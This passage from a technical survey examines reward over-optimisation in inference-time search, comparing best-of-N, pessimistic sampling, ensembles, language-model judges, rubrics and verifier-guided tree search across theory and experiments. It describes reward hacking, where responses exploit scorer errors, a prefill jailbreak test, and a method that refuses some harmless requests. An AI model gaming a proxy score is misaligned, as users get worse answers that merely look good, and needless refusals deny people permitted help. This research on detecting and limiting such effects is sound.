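Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting, β, to control how far the method trusts the score. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes N responses, and the feedback function scores them.
2. The program finds a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is 1. This quantity becomes a response's weight.
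3. The base model writes up to N more responses. The program accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a spare sample.

A response that scores below the cutoff is never selected. Above the cutoff, a response's weight increases linearly with its score, so a very high score gives only a moderate advantage. No response can become more than about R/β times as likely as it is under the base model, however large N is.

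In the example with evenly spread scores, InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.125 has a cutoff that settles at 0.5 when there are many samples. Its expected true reward is then 0.65, slightly above the 0.62 of best-of-4, which can also raise a response's probability at most fourfold. Drawing more samples keeps the expected true reward of InferenceTimePessimism close to 0.65, but that of best-of-N falls to 0.18 with 32 samples.

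The user must still choose β. With β = 0.005, which allows a twentyfold increase, the expected true reward in the same example is only 0.23. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which the user may not know. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the term describes its guaranteed performance. Actual performance can decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it will not fall below that level.

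They also object to the target distribution from the first section, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β). On a 0-to-1 scale with β = 0.1, this can raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to about 22,000, so a small error in a high score can have a very large effect. For some problems, no choice of β gives the best guarantee.

### Average reward or win rate

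Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. Because developers train and test most reward models on comparisons, Sriraman and Block measure the scorer's error as the share of random response pairs that it orders wrongly. A pair that is tied under the true reward or the scorer's reward, but not both, counts as half an error. This pairwise error is 9.6% in the example with evenly spread scores. They also replace average true reward with win rate, the probability that a method's response beats a fresh response from the base model.

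The pairwise error depends only on the order of the scores, as does best-of-N's choice of response. The squared error also depends on the scale of the scores. When only comparisons are available, Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most about

N × e × log(1/e) + (the share of π* that remains out of reach)

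where e is the pairwise error. The share out of reach is the part of π* that the method could not reproduce even if it raised every response's base probability M-fold, with M = N / log(1/e). If π* consists of the best 5% of responses, half of it is out of reach at M = 10 and none at M = 20. Sriraman and Block then prove that no method of sampling and scoring can improve on a well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor.

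The two results do not contradict each other.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's error | Average squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The harm done by an imperfect scorer can depend on whether the goal is a high average reward or a high win rate. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are brilliant, with a true reward of 100, and the rest have true rewards between 0 and 1. With a scorer that misses the brilliant ones, the user loses about 99 points of average reward. The win rate against the base model hardly changes, because a brilliant response beats 99.5% of the base model's responses (counting ties as half) and the best ordinary response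 beats 99%. Huang and colleagues prove their limits with cases like this, in which rare responses make a large difference to the average.

Either measure of error can also be large while the other is small. A scorer that multiplies every true reward by ten has no pairwise error but a large squared error. If most responses have nearly equal true rewards, tiny random errors can scramble their order while the squared error stays close to zero.

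For rewards that only mark a response right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both analyses find well-tuned best-of-N to be optimal. The dispute therefore doesn't matter to someone searching for a program that passes its tests. For other objectives, the choice between the two measures depends on how much harm a bad response can do. Win rate suits a user who wants the more pleasant of two summaries, but it is a poor measure for medical advice because it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses.

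Best-of-N can still over-optimise when results are measured by win rate. In the example with evenly spread scores, its win rate rises from 50% to 66% at N = 4, then falls to 21% at N = 32. At a pairwise error of 10%, the guarantee becomes useless before N reaches 10. Many reward models have higher error rates, so the proof alone cannot explain good results with hundreds of samples.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N responses, ranks them by score and returns one at random from the best N/M. With N = 100 and M = 4, it picks one of the top 25. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Beyond that point, drawing more samples with M fixed locates the top 1/M of responses more precisely but doesn't narrow that fraction. The guarantee never gets worse as N grows.

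In the running example, picking from the top quarter gives an expected true reward of 0.68, which is better than either best-of-4 or InferenceTimePessimism with the same fourfold limit. But picking from the top 5% gives 0, because those responses are all worthless. The user must choose M well, as with β. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method when protection against a large N is unnecessary.

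They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's win rate can be arbitrarily worse than their method's. Each method is therefore optimal only for the goal and kind of error its designers assumed.

### How much reward there is to gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much any method could gain for a given penalty on drifting away from the base model. Their starting point is the ideal distribution from the first section, with probabilities proportional to P(y | x) × exp(score/β). They prove that

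gain in average score = β × [KL(ideal, base) + KL(base, ideal)]

The two KL divergences differ because each averages over a different distribution. The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio of each response's ideal probability to its base probability. This logarithm equals score/β minus a constant, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

The same paper gives a more useful version for someone who has only samples from the base model:

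gain in true reward = covariance of (true reward, w), where w = exp(score/β) / average of exp(score/β)

Here w is the factor by which a response becomes more likely. Search improves the true reward only if it tends to make better responses more likely. In tests on safety and summarisation, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough to estimate the possible gain in score, although a small β requires more. A user who can rate the samples could also estimate the gain in true reward this way before running a search.

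The earlier example of three responses shows what happens when the score is wrong. A, B and C had base probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and scores of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the true rewards of A and B equal their scores, but C is worthless.

| Penalty β | Chance of C | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5% | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 11% | 1.55 | **1.22** |
| 1 | 21% | 1.81 | 1.18 |
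| 0.5 | 52% | 2.39 | 0.83 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace this loss to the factor exp(error/β). A score that is one point too high multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 when β = 1, and by 7.4 when the penalty is weakened to β = 0.5.

One way to reduce the mistakes is to average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using an imperfect score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n models, so four models would halve it and 100 would cut it to a tenth. The proof requires that the models' errors on each response average out to zero. This is plausible for errors from accidents of training, such as which examples a model saw first, but not for a preference for length that all the models learned from the same raters. Averaging does not correct the scores of responses that every model overrates.

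Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, to their theoretical limit. For any given KL divergence from the base model, its average reward was at or near the maximum. PPO and another reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, gained substantially less. In the example with evenly spread scores, best-of-4 also comes close to the limit, with an average proxy score of 0.800, when no method with the same KL divergence can exceed about 0.804. However, these comparisons use the score that the method is maximising, so a near-maximum result means better responses only if that score is accurate.

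### Rare, extreme errors

The limits above assume scores on a bounded scale or measure only their order. Reward models often have no upper limit, so a single mistake can be very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the result then depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true quality and X is the error, and ask what happens to V when a method accepts only responses with U above a threshold t. (With a threshold that admits the top quarter, this is Sriraman and Block's method.)

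An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Then one response in 1,000 has an error above 10, while about one in 10²³ has a quality above 10, so a score over 10 is almost certainly due to error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of responses scoring above t falls back to the base model's average as t rises.

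If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average true quality rises without limit as t rises. For example, when quality and error follow the same normal distribution, a response with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3, so the score overstates quality, but a higher score still indicates a better response.

Limiting KL divergence from the base model does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the score. A method could very occasionally return a response whose score is far too high and otherwise behave exactly like the base model. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, while its KL divergence stayed close to zero and its true quality was no better than the base model's.

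Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. They then used an optimiser to construct token sequences with high scores, which the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to generate. Returning the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 while adding 13 to the KL divergence. This suggests that ordinary sampling would not find such scoring errors, at least with these two models. But the optimiser searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

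The proof for light tails also requires the scorer's errors to be independent of response quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. In one of their examples, a scorer is accurate on very good and very bad responses but makes random errors on average ones. The errors have light tails and a mean of zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go mainly to average responses whose scores were raised by error, and beyond some point, raising the score threshold no longer improves quality.

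A bounded feedback function, such as a grade from 1 to 10 or the share of required words, rules out heavy tails. A function that adds a point for every mention of a product is unbounded. Setting a maximum is an easy precaution, but it can distort a goal in which extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where an agent with capped rewards would ignore huge gains and losses. A maximum is also not enough by itself, since the scores in the running example never exceed 1 and best-of-N still fails.

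### From independent samples to trees

Most of these proofs take the scorer's accuracy as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a program can learn the user's standard well enough from examples. They assume that each response is either acceptable or not, and that the base model writes an acceptable one with probability at least γ. If the program first samples (1/γ) × log(1/δ) candidates, at least one will be acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. For γ = 5% and δ = 1%, that is 93 candidates.

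To pick an acceptable response, Hanneke and colleagues' method learns to compare pairs of responses and runs a tournament among the candidates. They prove that some method can succeed if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the possible standards allow every combination of winners. If the user's standard is one of 1,000 known rules, the dimension is at most nine, because ten pairs have 1,024 combinations. If the user's taste could be completely different for every prompt, the dimension is infinite, and no amount of data is enough.

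The proofs about best-of-N and its variants also cover only independent samples of complete responses, whereas in tree search the early scores determine what the base model writes next. Sriraman and Block leave this kind of adaptive sampling to future work.

Best-of-128 can make a response at most 128 times as likely as it was under the base model, and the proofs use this limit to control the effect of rare errors. TreeBoN also starts with 128 openings, but it then continues each surviving prefix in four ways, and does this three times. It can therefore make a response up to 128 × 4³ = 8,192 times as likely while generating the same number of tokens. This helps it find a rare mistake as much as a rare good response, so a value of N that is safe for best-of-N may not be safe for a tree search that generates as many tokens.

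Rohatgi and colleagues show that an exact value function for partial responses can save an exponential amount of work. Suppose a response is acceptable only if the right one of two equally likely choices is made at each of 20 steps. Only one complete response in 1,048,576 qualifies, but a program that can recognise a wrong choice immediately needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total.

Small errors in a value function can accumulate as the text gets longer. In one example, the base model chooses evenly among the tokens a, b and c, and the user wants text without c. The value function is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, so the program picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 tokens, this shifts the number of a's by half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 tokens, the shift is nearly five standard deviations, which gives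 a number of a's that the intended distribution would almost never produce.

Their remedy, VGB, randomly either adds a token or erases the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the value function and the base model. This lets the program back out of a prefix that the value function overrated. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of errors in the value function, the result does not get worse as responses get longer.

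VGB samples from a target distribution that depends on the score of the finished response, rather than searching for the highest score. Backtracking can correct a bad forecast about a prefix, but if the feedback function scores a finished response too highly, VGB will sample accurately from the wrong distribution. None of these proofs covers a search that prunes prefixes to maximise an incorrect score.

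## Experiments that select among complete responses

In theory, the effect of a larger N depends on how good the highest-scoring responses really are. Measuring this takes the true quality of thousands of responses to each prompt, which is more than people can rate. Most experimenters therefore use a substitute for the true reward. For mathematics or code, this can be a check of the answer. For open-ended prompts, it is usually a large reward model, called the gold model, which also labels the training data for a smaller proxy:

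1. The base model writes pairs of responses, and the gold model marks the better response in each pair.
2. The experimenter trains the proxy on these comparisons.
3. The base model writes a large pool of responses to each test prompt, and both reward models score them all.
4. For each N, the experimenter calculates the average gold score of the response that the proxy would select.

The fourth step needs no new responses. If a pool of S responses is ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the response at rank i wins a random draw of N with probability

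C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with N = 2, the top response wins half the time, the second a third of the time, the third a sixth of the time, and the last never. One pool therefore gives the whole curve.

### The original curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They fitted the gold score with

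R(d) = d × (α − βd), where d = √(KL divergence)

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the rate. The formula was chosen from results up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1.00 when N is about 150. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.20, the peak rises to 1.25 but comes at about N = 1,400. The best N is therefore hard to guess in advance, because a small improvement in the proxy can change it nearly tenfold.

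Larger proxies had a lower β. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of base model. The larger model gained less from search because its responses were better to begin with, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

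They attribute most of the decline to systematic errors, such as a learned preference for length, rather than to random noise in the proxy.

The same paper found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did, as measured by KL divergence, for the same change in gold score. The relationship between gold score and proxy score was more similar across the two methods. A KL divergence that is safe for best-of-N is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another method, probably including tree search.

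The gold model's scores can differ from people's preferences, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long responses, padding raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement. The curves may therefore show less over-optimisation than a user would experience.

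### More comparisons allow more search

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

The highest gold score that each proxy reached at any N grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so returns diminish sharply. Under this formula, after a 500-fold increase in M from 600 to 300,000, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only 77% as much to the score as the first.

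The formula fitted the smallest proxy's results well (R² = 0.992), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The data ruled out growth in proportion to √M (0.803). With random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the peak followed the same general pattern, though the fit was slightly looser.

They also derived a limit on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

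K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits search, and the logarithm of M limits information. For best-of-100, K is 3.6, so the gain cannot exceed 2.69σ. A perfect scorer with normally distributed rewards would gain 2.51σ.

Once K exceeds the second term, more search cannot raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation. Since K is about log N − 1 for best-of-N, N should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The derivation treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so it does not give an exact N for a real system. But someone who trains a reward model on only a few personal comparisons should keep N small.

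### Different proxies, different thresholds

Khalaf and colleagues' tests show how much the curve can vary even among proxies of the same size. Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and each proxy had 44 million. They trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with 25% of the labels randomly wrong. They used four random seeds for each combination and tested the proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

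With some proxies, the true reward followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as N increased. With others, it fell as soon as N exceeded 1, so the best policy was not to search. In a few cases it fell or stayed flat at first and then improved at large N. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.

Oddly, some proxies trained on more data made the true reward decline immediately. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that these proxies' errors appear at smaller N, but they did not test this explanation. Many reward models in use have around 8 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as these proxies, so early declines may be less common in practice.

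A simpler, controlled experiment tested their remedy, hedging. The base model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy matched the true reward except on the top 5% of responses, where it reversed their order. From about N = 50 onward, soft best-of-N with the ideal setting achieved about 10% more reward than ordinary best-of-N.

That result is a best case because the researchers used the true rewards to choose the setting. They also defined "reward" as the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%, rather than as its average quality.

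Curves averaged over hundreds of prompts can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose half of a user's prompts match the running example from the theory section, in which the top 5% of responses are worthless, and for the other half only the top 0.5% are. The best N is 4 for the first group and 14 for the second. The best single N for both groups is 6, which gives an average true reward of 0.71, compared with 0.74 if the user tunes N separately for each group. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if search lowered the true reward on some prompts from the start.

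### Mathematics with a checkable answer

Huang and colleagues, who developed InferenceTimePessimism, used questions with known answers in their main tests, so they didn't need a gold model. With OASST, a general preference reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the grade-school set, and on MATH, a harder one. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the base model. Best-of-N used N = 8,192.

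| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12% | **+4%** | −20% | **+10%** |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22% | **+25%** | **+47%** | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | **+58%** | +57% | **+133%** | +130% |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | **+64%** | +53% | **+102%** | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 samples gave worse answers than taking just one. With the two strongest, best-of-N did at least as well as the more cautious method. Many of the differences between methods are within the margin of error, but ARMO-RM's 11-point difference on GSM8K exceeds it.

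The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose pessimism's best setting afterwards but fixed best-of-N at a very large N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, which agrees with the theory for answers that are either right or wrong. The choice of reward model mattered much more. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM changed best-of-N's result on GSM8K from −12% to +64%.

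Checking responses against a known answer is more objective than scoring them with a gold model, but it measures only part of what a user may want. A response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning would still count as fully correct.

### Combining several scorers

If reward models make different mistakes, a search could select only the responses that several models score highly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree.

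| Response | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | **1.9** | **2.0** |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 4.5 | **2.2** | 1.0 | 0.9 |

One very high score is enough for B to win on the average, but not under the other two rules. Coste and colleagues found a similar pattern with 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They saw no over-optimisation when best-of-N used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but averaging led to over-optimisation when 25% of the labels were wrong.

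An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this compute by giving one reward model three output layers instead of training three models. In a reinforcement learning test, this design led to gold scores similar to those of the full ensemble.

A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), gives a less optimistic view of ensembles in general. It cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

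Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much an ensemble loses when its models make the same mistakes. In their example, m equally good scorers choose between two answers, and any two scorers' results have correlation η. If the correct answer leads by 1 point on average with variance σ², the combined accuracy is

Φ(√[m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ² = 4, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Four independent scorers are right 84% of the time, and a large enough group is almost never wrong. But with a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reach only 74%, and no number of them can exceed 76%.

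SLOP, the method in the paper, gives each scorer its own weight and chooses the weights using 200 examples with known answers. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a model that answered 63% correctly with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. When the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, SLOP gave it a negative weight, so a higher score from the proxy counted against an answer.

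For grade-school mathematics, four language models each scored solutions by the average log-probability they gave to the tokens. The results below are averages over N from 20 to 200, and the best-of-N column uses whichever of several scores performed best.

| Base model | No search | Best-of-N | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | **62.8%** |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | **66.0%** |
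| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | **76.9%** |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | **84.5%** | 84.3% |

SLOP scored one to three points higher than best-of-N with the weaker base models but did not improve on it with the strongest. Phi-3.5-mini, also one of the four scorers, answered 81.5% of the questions correctly by itself, so someone with access to all four models would do better to ask it directly than to use it to choose among the weaker models' answers.

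Calibration for mathematics needs only 200 correct answers to grade every candidate. For a subjective goal, the same procedure with 200 candidates per prompt could require 40,000 ratings.

### Searching with the reward model's gradient

Lin and Zhang's GGRO method (*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, 2026) generates fewer candidates and uses the reward model to help write them. When the base model becomes very uncertain about the next token, GGRO calculates the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the score would change if a different token appeared there. It inserts the token with the most favorable gradient, and the base model continues from there. After a few attempts, GGRO keeps the segment with the highest reward.

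On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell as N rose from 2 to 48, while its reward kept increasing. GGRO's accuracy kept rising as the number of attempts per segment increased from one to eight. In the main comparison, best-of-N with 64 samples still raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 44.1% without search to 52.5%, and GGRO raised it to 54.0%.

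GGRO's reward levelled off, so it may have avoided over-optimisation partly by optimising less. A fairer test would compare the two methods' accuracy at the same reward, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Choosing segments without the gradient gave 52.9%, so the gradient added about one point on this test.

GGRO made a larger difference to safety. The researchers started the model's responses to harmful requests with text that encouraged it to comply. These attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. But GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

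GGRO took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 minutes for best-of-64, but it was slower on short chat responses. GGRO needs access to the reward model's internal calculations, so it will not work with a word count, software tests or a judge that the user can reach only by sending text.

### Language model judges

Over-optimisation can be avoided at commonly used values of N. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested two language model judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on open-ended tasks. Their selections beat a single response in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. If these judges have a hacking threshold on such tasks, it is probably above 40 candidates for most tasks.

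A judge can also accept far too many incorrect answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges on programming problems with 16 candidate solutions each, using unit tests as the true reward and not showing the judges a correct solution. The paper measures inflation, which is positive when a judge accepts too many incorrect programs. Inflation was 0.59 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged those programs.

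Changing one word to make the instructions lenient instead of strict switched Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. A user who writes the judge's prompt could cause the same change without noticing.

Asking the judge to write its own solution before scoring reduced inflation, but only for judges able to solve the problem. It made Qwen3-1.7B worse, and models larger than Qwen3-8B benefited no more than Qwen3-8B did.

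Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge will perform in best-of-N. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the correct piece of work from a group containing four to seven flawed alternatives. Some of this drop is expected because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge is right about 90% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the correct response above all of five alternatives only 59% of the time. The drop alone is therefore not evidence of over-optimisation, but it does show that a judge with high pairwise accuracy can quickly become less accurate at picking the best response as N grows.

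### Rubrics

Most recent evidence on over-optimising rubrics comes from training rather than search. Training can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does, so over-optimisation may do more harm in training. The rubrics' weaknesses still matter for search, because it maximises the same scores.

A rubric can be incomplete even if the judge applies it perfectly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubric scores. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete answers that explicitly covered each item. It penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material less, so the trained model got worse in those respects.

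A weak judge adds its own errors. In an experiment in *STAR-GRPO* (2026), GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics during training, and a separate judge evaluated the results. The model from standard training scored 0.564 with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.271 with the separate judge. Giving less weight to unreliable scores lowered the first figure to 0.549 and raised the second to 0.317. Choosing between the two models by their GPT-4o-mini scores would therefore have selected the one that the separate judge rated lower.

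Rubric scores can also produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) observed it on tasks unlike those in training, and leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Repairing the rubric seems better suited to search, where the user can look at the highest-scoring responses, add a criterion for whatever is wrong with them and search again.

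## Experiments that steer partial responses

A wrong score in best-of-N can only cause a wrong choice among finished responses, but in tree search it can also change which responses the base model writes. If the feedback function underrates a good opening, the search drops it, and the base model never writes the good responses that start that way. A better judge at the end can't select those responses because they aren't among the candidates.

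Suppose a mathematics problem has two natural first steps. The base model starts by factoring 30% of the time, and half of those solutions reach the right answer. The other 70% of the time it starts by expanding, which never works. A verifier scores candidate first steps, and the search continues only from the highest-ranked ones. Suppose also that the candidates always include both first steps, and that the verifier ranks factoring first on 80% of problems like this one and expanding first on the other 20%. The table gives the solved fraction (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) for this search and for repeated sampling, which writes independent solutions and prunes nothing.

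| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | **40%** |
| 4 | 48% | **75%** |
| 8 | 73% | **80%** |
| 16 | **93%** | 80% |
| 32 | **99%** | 80% |

The search starts well ahead because it usually avoids the dead end. But it cannot solve more than 80% of the problems, because every solution it writes for the rest begins by expanding.

### Search against repeated sampling

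In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found the same crossover with real models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. At each step, their beam search extended each of b partial solutions in eight ways, scored the 8b candidates and kept the best b. Repeated sampling generated b independent solutions.

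The researchers tried two kinds of verifier. For the outcome verifier, they sampled 50 or 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a model to predict that result from a partial solution. They trained the process verifier to predict whether each step is correct, using step labels from an open dataset called Math-Shepherd.

With one finished solution, process-guided search on GSM8K led repeated sampling by more than 20 points, but it was behind with 16. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook outcome-guided search at four solutions. With 32 solutions, search trailed repeated sampling in every combination.

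| Verifier | Deficit on GSM8K | Deficit on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | about 10 points | about 20 points |
| Process | about 5 points | nearly 30 points |

The comparison gives the methods equal numbers of finished solutions, not equal computation. Search generated roughly eight candidates for every step it kept, so it produced far more text to reach 32 solutions, and it still performed worse.

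MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The next table shows how many points search gained or lost relative to sampling with DeepSeekMath. For the last two rows, the researchers removed all problems of that level from the training data.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
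| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

(The process verifier's deficits average 32 points over the five levels, a little more than the "nearly 30%" that Yu and colleagues give for MATH as a whole.)

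At 32 solutions, search generally trailed sampling by more on hard problems, where it is supposed to help most because good solutions are rare. Part of this is probably a ceiling effect, since sampling has little room to do better if search already solves almost every level 1 problem. With the outcome verifier, removing level 5 from the training data increased search's deficit on that level from 23.9 points to 32.8. A user who applies an existing verifier to a new kind of task faces a similar gap in training data.

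The process verifier did worse than the outcome verifier on MATH, but this may be weak evidence about process verifiers in general. Yu and colleagues noticed that the Math-Shepherd labels were noisy and sometimes missing, and suspect that this hurt the process verifier's performance.

### Where the right answers went

When search fails, either the base model never generated a good step or the verifier discarded the good ones. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues examined outcome-guided searches that kept eight paths out of 64 candidates. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several completions (four for GSM8K, 16 for MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had valid candidates at some step and kept none of them.

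Proposing more candidates did not solve this. In tests of the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates, larger pools contained a valid candidate for more problems, but the share of problems on which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. In complete searches that kept eight paths, proposing more candidates per step also failed to raise the fraction of problems solved and sometimes lowered it.

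Joo and Klabjan (2026) offer a theory of these failures in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They treat each score as a true value plus an error. A search that keeps one path fails when a dead end scores higher than every candidate that can still reach the right answer.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and a viable candidate's true value is two standard deviations above that of a dead end. The viable candidate loses to one dead end 8% of the time. Against seven, it loses 29% of the time, because it loses if any of the seven scores higher. The losses also accumulate, since a search cannot recover its last viable path after dropping it. If each step has a 3% chance of dropping that path, 54% of searches are still viable after 20 steps.

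Joo and Klabjan warn that a larger pool gives more dead ends a chance at a lucky score, but it also contains more viable candidates. In the same example, eight viable candidates against 56 dead ends lose 7% of the time, compared with 29% for one against seven. Independent errors therefore don't explain why larger pools failed to help in the experiments. Shared errors are a better explanation, because a verifier that overrates expanding as an approach overrates every candidate that expands, and a larger pool contains more of them.

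Pruning can fail even when the value function is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct such a case, in which beam search discards every response that starts with a particular token unless the beam is exponentially wide. For a response of 40 tokens, any beam of up to 524,288 prefixes fails. As in Rashid and colleagues' counterexample, a value that averages over many endings can fail to reflect one excellent ending.

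### Keeping candidates that differ

If errors are shared, a search can protect itself by keeping candidates that don't resemble each other. Joo and Klabjan choose the set of m candidates that maximises

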